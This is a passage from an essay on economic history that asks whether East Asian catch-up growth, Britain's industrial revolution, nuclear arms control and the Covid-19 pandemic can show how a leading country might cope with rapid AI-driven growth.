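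Between 1966 and 1990, poor and rich countries both invested about 20% of their output on average, although the money bought fewer machines in poor countries. A shortage of capital therefore explains only part of the gap between rich and poor, and a difference in methods must explain much of the rest. This does not prove that South Korea grew mainly by closing the gap in methods, since it could have been one of the few countries that grew mainly by adding capital.

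### Young and Krugman on accumulation

Economists try to separate the two sources with growth accounting. The usual formula is

output growth = *s* × capital growth + (1 − *s*) × labour growth + total factor productivity growth

where *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. If *s* is a third, capital grows by 12% a year and labour by 3%, the two together add 4 + 2 = 6 points. If output grew by 8%, the remaining 2 points are total factor productivity growth.

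Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, applied this method to Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Output per person had grown by 6% to 7% a year for two and a half decades. But a growing share of the population had jobs, workers had more schooling, and many had moved out of farming. After allowing for these changes, Young found that output per worker outside agriculture had grown by only 3% to 4% a year. Except in Hong Kong, investment had also doubled, tripled or quadrupled as a share of output. The remaining growth, attributed to productivity, was well within the range of Latin America and the rich countries.

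Singapore was the extreme case. Young had already found in *A Tale of Two Cities* (1992) that productivity accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth in Hong Kong's income per person in the 1970s and 1980s, but almost none of Singapore's. Yet Singapore had accumulated far more capital, and its government had pushed it into technologically advanced industries.

The economist Paul Krugman made these findings famous in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, a 1994 essay in Foreign Affairs. Krugman wrote that the Soviet economy had once been "one of the wonders of the world", and argued that the Asian economies, like the Soviet one, had grown by mobilising resources. He attributed Singapore's growth to "perspiration rather than inspiration" in a passage carried in The Irish Times' *Fading smiles on the faces of the tigers*.

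Growth that comes from adding workers and capital has to slow. A country can move most of its adults into work only once, and if it already invests 40% of its output, it cannot quadruple that share. Each additional machine also adds less output when the number of workers stays the same.

### Hsieh's reply from wages and returns

If Singapore had accumulated capital without improving its methods, its machines should have become steadily less profitable. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked whether they had. All income from output goes to workers or the owners of capital, so if output grows faster than labour and capital, workers must be earning more per hour or owners more per machine. Productivity growth should therefore equal the sum of wage growth and growth in the return on capital, each weighted by its share of income.

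Suppose labour and capital each receive half of national income and wages rise by 3% a year. Productivity is then flat if the return on capital falls by 3% a year, but grows by 1.5% a year if the return holds steady. Hsieh found that the return in Singapore had held steady.

Fernald and Neiman (2011) compare the two economists' results in *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*. The figures are annual averages for roughly 1970 to 1990.

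| | Output growth | Productivity growth, Young | Productivity growth, Hsieh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8.1% | −0.5% | 1.8% |
| South Korea | 9.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Taiwan | 8.8% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Hong Kong | 7.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The two methods nearly agree on South Korea, where productivity accounts for about a fifth of output growth. In Taiwan it accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths, depending on the method. Hsieh's summary puts the disagreement over Taiwan at one percentage point a year instead of 1.6. Even on Hsieh's figures, extra labour and capital account for more than half of output growth in all four economies.

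Singapore is the only case where the methods give different answers about whether productivity grew at all. Fernald and Neiman traced the difference to a split between ordinary firms and firms, many of them foreign, that the government favoured with cheap loans and low taxes. Hsieh's data on the cost of capital came from the ordinary firms and missed the growing subsidies to the favoured ones. Young's data counted monopoly profits as part of the return on capital, and those profits were shrinking relative to capital. After allowing for both problems, they found that Singapore's technology had got slightly worse on average, which is close to Young's result. It improved in the ordinary firms, whose output grew by about 6% a year, and declined in the favoured ones, whose output grew by nearly 10%.

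This suggests that total factor productivity is a poor measure of borrowed knowledge, since firms with some of the best foreign connections in Asia are unlikely to have known less in 1990 than in 1970. When a Korean shipyard bought a modern Japanese crane, the statistics recorded more capital, although the crane's design drew on decades of other people's engineering. Productivity can also rise without anyone borrowing a foreign idea, as when a government stops telling farmers what to plant and harvests improve. *Krugman and Young revisited*, a survey of the dispute, notes that Krugman consistently treated efficiency and technical progress as the same thing.

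Young's figures therefore show that East Asian countries added a great deal of capital and labour, but not that they could have grown as fast with only the designs they had in 1960.

### China as productivity catch-up

Better technology also makes investment more profitable, and economists disagree about how to count the extra investment. If a new method makes every factory 10% more productive, people build more factories until returns fall back to normal. Ordinary growth accounting attributes the growth from those extra factories to capital, but one could equally well attribute it to the new method, because people would not have built them without it.

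In China, the share of growth credited to productivity depends heavily on how it is counted. In a 2023 version of their paper, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues put growth in Chinese income per person at 8.3% a year from 1995 to 2019. Total factor productivity grew by 3.1% a year, which is 37% of the total. They assumed that capital earns half of all income, so each point of productivity growth adds two points to output growth once investment has responded. If that investment response is included, productivity explains 6.2 points, or 75%.

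Both percentages are right, but they assume different levels of investment. If Chinese firms had invested just as much without improving their methods, income per person would have grown by about 5% a year. If they had instead cut investment as returns fell, it would have grown by about 2%. The second figure is the better guide to a country with no knowledge to borrow, since few investors keep building factories that lose money.

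Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues then modeled China's productivity as catching up with America's, with a ceiling on the fraction of American technology that China can reach. In the model, China closes 8% of the remaining (logarithmic) distance to that ceiling each year, or about half of it in eight years. With different ceilings and speeds, the model also fits Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fairly well, especially in their first 25 years as middle-income economies.

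They also ran the model with the productivity catch-up left in but investment fixed at 45% of output, its 2009 level, regardless of how profitable it was. In later years the model economy grew much faster than the real one. China was evidently getting little out of its extra investment, some of which went into housing and infrastructure with low returns, and the return on Chinese capital fell sharply after 2008. Official figures may also have overstated how much China invested.

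The paper is weaker evidence that foreign knowledge caused the rise in productivity. It sets the ceiling and the speed to match the productivity China achieved, and it explicitly takes no position on the causes. The fit shows that productivity rose quickly and then slowed, as one would expect of imitation. But the curve could look the same if China had been removing its own bad policies, for example by letting private firms compete with state ones, and running out of bad policies to remove.

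### Why growth slows near the frontier

All the fast-growing Asian economies eventually slowed. In the model of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, Chinese income per person levels off at about 44% of that of the United States, and by 2043 total output grows faster in the United States than in China. They thought AI might improve on this, but that it was unlikely by historical standards. With a population shrinking by 1.2% a year, China would need productivity growth of 4.2% a year to keep total output growing by 3%.

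In 2013, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers had already predicted a Chinese slowdown for a more general reason. According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, Pritchett and Summers found that growth rates tend to return towards the average, and that rapid growth often ends in a sudden drop. They thought China's corruption and authoritarian government made such a drop more likely.

If exceptional growth is partly luck, it will fade whether a country is near the frontier or far from it. Brazil's boom faded around 1980, when the country was still far behind the leaders and had plenty left to copy. A slowdown alone therefore doesn't prove that a country has run out of things to copy.

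*Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (2006), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti, gives a reason why success at copying might cause trouble later. In their model, a firm can improve by adopting frontier technology or by inventing. Adoption goes well when experienced managers stay in charge and established firms make large investments, even if some managers are mediocre. Invention depends more on finding talented people, so it goes better when new firms can enter and weak managers lose their jobs. Policies that protect established firms can therefore speed up growth while a country is poor but slow it once the country is richer.

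In an invented example, a country's productivity is a fraction *a* of the frontier's. Institutions designed for copying give growth of 1.6/*a* per cent a year, and institutions designed for invention give 0.8/*a* + 1.2 per cent.

| Level relative to the frontier | Growth with copying institutions | Growth with inventing institutions |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Two-thirds | 2.4% | 2.4% |
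| Four-fifths | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Equal | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The country should switch when it reaches two-thirds of the frontier level. If it never switches and the frontier grows by 2%, it gets stuck at four-fifths of the frontier level. The three economists thought this could easily happen, because firms that grew rich under protection can afford to lobby for more of it.

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) that central planners can manage production when the methods are settled but do badly when nobody knows which technology will work. He thinks this has happened repeatedly. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person in space, but it then tried to develop computing in Zelenograd, a centrally controlled city, while firms in Silicon Valley were free to try many approaches at once. The Soviet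 Union collapsed as the computer revolution took off.

Frey's Japanese example concerns private firms. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes, according to the economist Edwin Mansfield. The groups of allied companies known as keiretsu were good at steady improvement but less good at inventing new kinds of product, and Japan stalled when innovation shifted towards software. Frey describes a similar pattern in French planning and Italian state-owned firms, which worked well after the war but later became obstacles. In the United States, by contrast, competition authorities made room for new firms by pursuing IBM and breaking up the telephone company AT&T.

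These cases are suggestive, but each has another explanation. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute Japan's poor performance after 1992 largely to the end of an asset-price bubble that had pushed output above its long-run path. The Soviet Union is even harder to interpret, because Krugman used it as an example of accumulation running into diminishing returns. Average Soviet productivity was also far below the American level when growth slowed, so planners still had a lot to copy. Their failure suggests that bad institutions can stop catch-up long before a country reaches the frontier.

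### What could carry over to a leading country

If borrowed knowledge explains East Asia's speed, a leading country cannot repeat it the same way, because it has nobody to borrow from. But *T* in Nelson and Phelps's original equation was the stock of known techniques, and even the most advanced country uses only some of what its scientists and best firms know. AI might help it work through this backlog. Suppose a leading country uses three-fifths of what is known, and AI advisers triple *c* from 0.03 to 0.09. Growth would rise from 2% to 6%, then fall to about 3% after ten years, because the country would have used up much of the backlog. Productivity would eventually be about 36% higher than without the advisers, which is a large gain but not explosive growth.

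Faster invention would raise growth more. Suppose instead that *c* stays at 0.03 and AI raises the growth of known techniques from 2% to 10% a year. Growth in the techniques people use would rise gradually, to about 6% after ten years, and approach 10% only later, when the country would be using less than a quarter of what was known. East Asia's record is evidence only about how fast people can adopt known techniques.

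The accumulation account looks more encouraging for fast growth at the frontier, since a leading country can also add capital. Young estimates that extra labour and capital added nearly 8 percentage points a year to South Korea's output growth. But some of that came from sources that a rich country has already used up. The United States has few farmers left to move into factories, and most of its adults have at least twelve years of schooling. It could invest more, but China's experience after 2008 suggests that very high investment brings disappointing returns when labour and methods don't keep pace.

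AI could change this by raising *s*, the weight on capital in the growth-accounting formula. At present, 12% annual growth in a country's capital adds about 4 percentage points to its output growth. If machines did so much of the work that *s* rose to 0.9, the same 12% would add almost 11 points. Binder's automated economy is close to the limiting case, where *s* is 1 and output grows as fast as capital. The East Asian booms cannot show whether AI will raise *s* that high, because Asian factories needed people to run them.

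East Asia's growth probably came from both borrowed knowledge and added capital, since imported designs kept investment profitable and investment made it possible to use them. An AI boom at the frontier would need substitutes for both the foreign designs and the new workers. Even in East Asia, accumulation added at most 8 or 9 percentage points a year to growth, well short of the 20% or 30% annual growth in the boldest AI forecasts.

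The source of growth also affects which institutions would suit an AI boom. If the boom consisted mostly of building more data centres, robots and power stations of known design, large firms working closely with government might do it well, as they did in Japan. If it depended on finding new uses for AI, Frey's argument implies that many competing firms would do better. Frey worries that competition is weakening in the leading countries, because the Chinese government has been favouring politically reliable companies and American firms use lobbying and restrictive job contracts to keep rivals out.

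## How societies coped when they had no template

No country has had an AI boom, so nobody knows from experience which institutions suit one. The closest evidence comes from societies that were the first to go through some other great change.

We can sort the historical cases by whether change was fast and whether a template existed. We call change fast if income per person grew for decades at several times the frontier's usual 2% a year.

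| | With a template | Without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | South Korea, Taiwan, China | No whole economy; in part, nuclear weapons from 1945 and the 2020 pandemic |
| Slow | Many poor countries since 1950 | Britain, about 1780 to 1850 |

South Korea could learn from countries that had industrialized earlier, but it still left many of its old people poor. Soviet planning after 1928 is a mixed case, because the government bought machines and factory designs from the West but ran them through untried institutions. Its seizure of farms and grain led to a famine that killed millions. Britain had no earlier industrial country to learn from, so it deserves the closest look.

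### How slowly Britain grew

Britain's industrial revolution was slow by modern standards. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that output per worker grew 0.43% a year between 1770 and 1800, 0.31% between 1800 and 1830, and 0.92% between 1830 and 1860. By 1840 the average British worker produced 44% more than in 1770. That much growth takes about eighteen years at the frontier's usual 2% a year, and about five at South Korea's pace between 1965 and 1990.

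The famous inventions took decades to raise productivity much. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. The early engines burned a lot of coal, and steam's largest contribution, about 0.4 points a year, came after 1850. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of workers. Crafts's review of the research, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), confirms that growth sped up gradually, without a take-off.

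Even slow growth was an achievement, because the population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts calculates that in earlier times the extra people would have pushed wages down by about a quarter, but wages actually rose slightly.

### Wages and output

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) gives the best-known evidence that British workers waited decades for their share of economic growth. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Allen named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

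Allen thinks the growth itself caused wages to lag behind output. New technology raised the demand for capital, so the rate of profit climbed from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%. Factory owners invested much of this money in more factories. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise in line with output. If Allen is right, workers could face a similar wait for higher wages after AI arrives, even if governments make no mistakes.

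Crafts repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output and found a smaller gap. The table gives growth per year. Allen's first period starts in 1760 and Crafts's in 1770.

| | Output per worker, Allen | Real wages, Allen | Output per worker, Crafts | Real wages, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% | 0.43% | 0.30% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | 0.31% | 0.15% |
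| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | 0.92% | 1.01% |

Between 1800 and 1830, the central years of Allen's pause, wages grew more slowly than output by 0.63 percentage points a year in Allen's figures, but by only 0.16 in Crafts's. Crafts also found that Allen's own method gives a 39% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, not 46%.

Allen and Crafts disagree most about how much of national income went to workers. Allen thinks labour's share fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts thinks it rose to 60%. The difference comes from how wages are adjusted for prices. Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought, because nobody had yet estimated year by year the prices of everything Britain produced. Workers spent most of their wages on food and housing, but British factories made goods such as cotton cloth, which became much cheaper. A mill that sells £100 worth of cloth and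 pays £50 in wages spends half its revenue on wages. If the price of cloth falls by a tenth and nothing else changes, wages take £50 out of £90, or 56%, although the workers can buy no more bread than before. On Crafts's figures, profits still rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but the increase came out of landowners' share.

Some historians think wages did better than either account allows. Researchers usually work out annual incomes from day wages, without knowing how many days people worked. *Unreal Wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) instead uses the pay of workers hired by the year, and concludes that the older estimates were too low for the industrial revolution. According to Crafts, their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840, and one by Gregory Clark rises by 46.5%. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either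 series. The range is wide, but all of these series show the average wage rising over the period.

Researchers also disagree about why British wages rose so slowly. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) attributes the slow rise to rapid population growth. Britain's experience may still be a useful guide to AI, even though populations in the leading countries are hardly growing now, because manufacturing robot workers would be something like an enormous population boom, and people would have to compete with the robots for work.

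### Spinners and weavers

In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor argues that wage statistics from the period are the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. They are unreliable, they leave out working hours, child labour, security and independence, and they average the winners with the losers.

Hand spinners were the largest group of losers. Around 1770, spinning wool, flax and cotton employed about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, nearly all of them women and children. Schneider reports in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that productivity in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, or about 7% a year. Change in this one trade was as fast as in South Korea, and nobody had an earlier example of how to respond.

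The new factories did not make up for the lost work. In 1851 the jobs the machines had directly created employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider compared what the writer Arthur Young saw on his travels around 1770 with replies from the same places to a government inquiry in 1834. Women had work in all of these places when Young visited. By 1834 half had little or irregular work for women, and none reported any spinning. Of all the parishes that replied to the inquiry, 14% had no work for women. Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider cannot say how many spinners found other jobs, but some parishes blamed the loss of spinning even though the inquiry had not asked about it.

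Mechanisation helped handloom weavers before it hurt them. Cheap machine-spun yarn increased the demand for weaving, and the number of weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Crafts gives their weekly pay as 75 old pence in 1770 and 276 in 1805. As power looms spread, pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers remained in 1850. Anyone who had used the weavers' situation in 1805 to predict what machines would do to them would have been badly wrong. People whose pay is now rising because AI makes their work more productive could be in the same position.

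New kinds of work did appear. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Few of these jobs would have gone to village women who had lost their spinning work.

### From the first factory law to real inspection

Members of Parliament noticed the harm to factory children fairly early. In 1800 about 20,000 apprentices worked in cotton mills, many of them orphans sent there by the Poor Law authorities. According to the UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*, an Act of 1802 limited apprentices to twelve hours a day and banned night work. It left inspection to local visitors, usually a magistrate and a clergyman, who often knew the owners socially. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates came to appoint fewer visitors, the visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register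 their mills. A House of Lords committee documented these failures in 1819. Parliament passed another Act that year and one more in 1831, but neither had an effective means of enforcement.

The Act of 1833 introduced the first salaried inspectors, by which time a child who had entered a mill at nine in 1802 would have been forty. Four inspectors covered 4,000 mills, and the UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* reports that many owners evaded the law.

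The inspectors had to work out their jobs as they went along. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, shows that they owed their posts to political patrons and paid for their travel out of their salaries. They often stayed and dined with the owners of the mills they inspected. One of their deputies failed to hand over fines promptly, and another seems to have pocketed some. Led by Leonard Horner, a geologist from a merchant family, the inspectors reformed their own office over the next twenty years. They took control of appointing the doctors who certified children's ages, and by the mid-1850s they were testing recruits more rigorously than almost any other government department.

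They could have learned some of this abroad. Cawood notes that the idea of public office as a duty to the state was better established in Prussia and France. But no other country had long experience of policing steam-powered factories.

Parliament filled the gaps slowly. It required owners to fence off dangerous machinery in 1844 and gave women and young people a ten-hour day in 1847, but owners exploited the vague definition of a working day until further Acts clarified it. According to the UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*, an Act of 1867 extended the rules to all factories with fifty or more workers but was hard to enforce because it covered so many places. Historians still disagree about how well the early inspectors did. A. E. Peacock (1984) called their prosecutions successful, but Bartrip disputed this in *Success or failure?* (1985).

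Ignorance explains only part of the delay. The government of 1833 relied on factory owners' support and disliked interfering in the economy, and most workers could not vote. A better example to copy would not have changed that. A modern democracy might well act sooner. But Britain also had a long time to act by the standards of AI forecasts. Between 1800 and 1830, roughly the period between the first Act and the first inspectors, output per worker rose by about 10%. If output per worker grew by 20% a year, the same increase would take six months.

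### Did Britain cope?

The first test of how well a society coped is whether most people's living conditions held up, and Britain narrowly passes. Average wages rose a little, though hundreds of thousands of spinners and weavers lost their livelihoods.

Britain did badly at correcting harms before they became permanent. The factory reforms of 1833 and 1847 could do little for adults who, as children, had been injured in the mills or kept out of school to work there. The effect on health is harder to judge. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport 2020) describes how national life expectancy rose until about 1820, then hardly improved until the 1870s. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in the largest towns was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blamed this partly on town governments that would not spend money on basic services.

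Davenport doubts that urban life expectancy fell dramatically, because the estimate for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone. Deaths among young children also rose in the countryside, and a more dangerous form of scarlet fever may account for much of the increase. *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, Davenport's reply to Szreter and Mooney, uses their method and still finds no dramatic fall. Industry may therefore have shortened fewer lives than historians once thought. Even so, life expectancy in the richest industrial economy of the time did not clearly improve for about fifty years.

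Britain avoided political collapse, revolution and mass violence, although cavalry killed about eighteen people at a reform meeting in Manchester in 1819. When farm labourers rioted against threshing machines in 1830, the courts hanged nineteen and transported hundreds to Australia. Parliament gave more men the vote in 1832. About a million people died in the Irish famine after 1845 under the same Parliament, but the causes were potato blight and the government's poor response rather than industrialisation.

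### Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1968

Governments have faced much faster change without a close template, but only in some parts of life. Diplomats in 1945 had experience limiting battleships and banning poison gas, but had never dealt with a weapon that could destroy a city in seconds.

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and the next year proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States alone had around 30,000 warheads.

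| Measure | Year | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites | 1957 | 12 |
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | 1963 | 18 |
| Ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 1963 | 18 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 23 |

Governments learned some of what they needed to know from accidents. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers expected, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. People in many countries began to campaign against testing, but governments took nine more years to agree on a partial ban.

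The hotline between Washington and Moscow came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He later announced on the radio that he would withdraw the missiles. People had suggested a direct line before the crisis, but the crisis convinced the two governments to act, and they had a teleprinter link working within a year.

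Other lessons came too late to help. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers discussed invading Cuba. Thirty years later, at a conference in Havana, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, learned that Soviet forces on the island had already been armed with short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

Nuclear arms control came late but probably still did a lot of good. Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees nuclear weapons as one of several disruptive changes that people eventually learned to govern. But Makrehchi warns that treaties may be too slow for AI, because AI models spread much more easily than rare nuclear materials.

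The comparison with AI is also limited because nuclear weapons belonged to a handful of governments and left most people's jobs and schools much as they were, while an AI transformation would change those too.

### The pandemic of 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic affected almost everyone's work and schooling within weeks. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020. The American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days, and a volunteer received the first trial dose in March. Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome appeared. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

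Scientists could move this quickly because they had a partial template. Researchers had worked for decades on mRNA, the technology behind both vaccines, and earlier outbreaks of related viruses had shown them which protein to target. Governments also helped by paying for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

Other public institutions did less well. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in early February 2020, and regulators did not let other laboratories use their own tests freely until the end of the month. The World Health Organization announced that March that the virus was not airborne, and did not plainly call it airborne until December 2021. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, countries adopted an agreement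 on handling future pandemics, but they still had to settle a disputed annex on sharing samples of new viruses.

Institutions responded quickly where they could adapt something that already existed. In March 2020 the British government promised to pay 80% of the wages of employees whom firms sent home. It made the first payments about a month later, because the tax office already had payroll records from nearly every employer. Germany had run a similar scheme for decades.

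Recent experience with a similar disease also helped. South Korea had mishandled an outbreak of MERS, a related virus, in 2015, and then changed its laws so that officials could approve tests and trace contacts quickly. They approved their first Covid-19 test in early February 2020. By the end of the year, South Korea had reported about 900 deaths, while the United States, with six times the population, had reported about 350,000. The countries differed in other ways, such as how readily people wore masks, so South Korea's experience with MERS explains only part of the gap.

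The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. More than a billion children missed school, and some of them never made up the lost learning. By the standards of coping used here, many countries failed to prevent permanent harm, though no major government collapsed.

If AI speeds up research, a working design may often arrive in days, a tested product in months and fair access to it years later, as happened in the pandemic that began in 2020. Agreeing on what to do might be harder than it was then, because almost everyone wanted the pandemic to end, while an AI boom would make some people very rich and they would want it to continue.

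### The missing case

No country's whole economy has ever changed fast for decades without another country ahead of it to copy, so there is no direct precedent, good or bad, for how a leading country would cope with 20% growth. The American boom during the Second World War comes closest. The United States was already the leading economy, and it grew at several times its usual rate for five years. But officials could draw on the mobilisation of 1917–18, and there were millions of unemployed people to put to work. Everyone also expected the boom to end with the war, and nobody had to decide how Americans would earn a living if it went on for thirty years.

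The indirect evidence is thin. Schneider and Hillary Vipond suggested in 2023 that the first industrial revolution may be the only past change large enough to serve as a precedent for the automation people now expect. Britain came through it, but one success could happen even if the odds were very poor. If coming through only means avoiding collapse, nuclear weapons and the pandemic can be added, making three successes out of three. Even if the chance of success had been only 50% each time, all three would still succeed one time in eight.

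The sample is also biased, because people mostly study the societies that survived. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. The Aztec empire fell in 1521, two years after Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico, and within a century disease and conquest had killed most of the region's people. Makrehchi argues that history offers no example of a change that people could not eventually govern, and lists the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, among the shocks that states and markets absorbed. That description fits Spain but leaves out the Aztecs, who also faced sudden change without a template.

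## What coping with a template shows about coping without one

There is no direct precedent for coping with AI, so people usually look to countries that grew quickly by catching up. They infer that because South Koreans came through thirty years of very fast growth, a rich country could come through something similar. South Korea had a template that the rich country would lack, so the strength of this inference depends on what the template did for South Korea.

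### What a template supplies

A template gives a latecomer at least seven kinds of help. A country at the AI frontier would lack some of them completely and others partly.

| Kind of help | What latecomers had | What a leading country would have with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the goal is reachable | Britain and the United States had already industrialised | None: no country lives mainly off the work of machines |
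| A picture of the end state | Officials could tour foreign mills, schools and cities | None, apart from forecasts |
| An order of steps | South Korea moved from textiles to steel and ships, then electronics, roughly as Japan had | Almost none: early uses of AI only hint at what comes next |
| Tested machines and laws | French reeling machines, Belgian central-bank rules | Some: firms can try AI on a small scale, and laws on pensions, unemployment pay and monopolies already exist |
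| Trained foreigners | A German major taught at Japan's Army War College in the 1880s | None who have been through the change |
| Outside lenders and markets | American aid, loans and customers | Some, while other countries' economies stay steady |
| Warning of known harms | Smog, slums and factory accidents elsewhere | Some: the harms of past industrialisation, but not those peculiar to AI |

Proof that a transformation can work, and a picture of its result, matter mostly in politics. A Japanese official who wanted to tax farmers to pay for railways could use Britain as an example, while an American president who asked people to accept losing their jobs would have only a forecast to show them.

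Tested machines were worth little until people could learn to use them. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of the technical books of 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese lacked words for much of the new machinery, so Japan's government produced a technical dictionary and paid for translations on a large scale. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

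Japan's exports changed at about the same time. In 1883, fifteen years after the Meiji government took power, 80% of them were still primary products such as raw silk. The share of manufactures then tripled in thirteen years. To check whether this was a coincidence, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry stood to gain from British inventions by measuring how closely its manuals resembled British patents. Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster. The link appears in Japan only once the books were available, and on average it does not appear in regions that lacked them.

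This is good evidence that a usable template speeds up growth, though Juhász and colleagues think the books were necessary but not sufficient. It doesn't show how well people coped, since exports can boom while people suffer. It also shows how much work a government had to do before a template was useful. Officials in South Korea and China who had studied in Japan later adopted similar policies, so they copied Japan's method of learning from abroad as well as its industries. The leading countries in AI don't have this problem with the technology, because their own engineers write the manuals, but nobody has written a manual on how to provide people with incomes if most wages disappear.

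### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the points of comparison between two things into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates with gas molecules and billiard balls. The positive analogy covers properties both have, such as mass, and the negative analogy covers properties only one has, such as the colour of billiard balls. The neutral analogy covers properties that scientists have not yet established as shared or unshared, and it is where they can learn something new from the comparison.

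The similarities between South Korea's boom and an AI boom include very fast growth and the disappearance of many people's occupations. One difference is that only South Korea had a template. Much else about how the two compare is unknown, most importantly whether an AI boom would create enough new work for the people it displaced, as South Korea's did.

A neutral point in an analogy may turn out not to hold. Niels Bohr's model of the atom matched hydrogen, which has one electron, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it failed for atoms with more than one. Similarly, an AI boom that left people most of the work might go much as South Korea's boom did, yet be a poor guide to an AI boom that left people very little work.

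Counting similarities doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and, in several cases, have moons. These similarities are real, but they don't show that a planet has what living things need. Hesse therefore required a causal link between the similarities and the conclusion. That is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and correctly predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, without knowing how any of the twelve caused the attraction. But Franklin could call for an experiment to test his prediction, whereas nobody can rerun South Korea's growth without Japan and the United States as templates.

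The philosopher Paul Bartha's test is looser than Hesse's and better suited to history. The test, set out in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020), starts by identifying the critical factors, the features that played an essential part in producing the outcome in the known case. At least one of them must have a known counterpart in the new case, and none may be known to be missing from it. Passing the test shows only that an argument's conclusion is worth investigating.

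The template is one possible cause of South Korea's success in coping, but the evidence that it helped South Koreans cope is weaker than the evidence that such models help countries grow. Many old people fell into poverty even though the government could have studied foreign pensions. Other possible causes are steady work for people leaving the farms, wages that rose with output, and families that looked after relatives.

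A less comfortable possibility is that some of South Korea's apparent stability was fear. *Asia's Next Giant* (Amsden, 1992), a study of the country's industrialisation, notes that the government had a policy on every aspect of development except labour relations, which it left largely to the Korea Central Intelligence Agency or the police. Fear cannot explain all of the stability, because South Korea went on growing fast for a decade after 1987, when it began to hold free presidential elections and strikes spread across the country. But if repression was critical in the earlier years, a democracy at the frontier would lack it, and few people would want to introduce it.

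If having a template was critical to coping, the argument from South Korea fails Bartha's test, because the leading country is known not to have one. If it was not critical, the argument depends mainly on jobs and wages, and AI's effect on those is unknown. In that case the argument passes the test, but only as a reason to look further.

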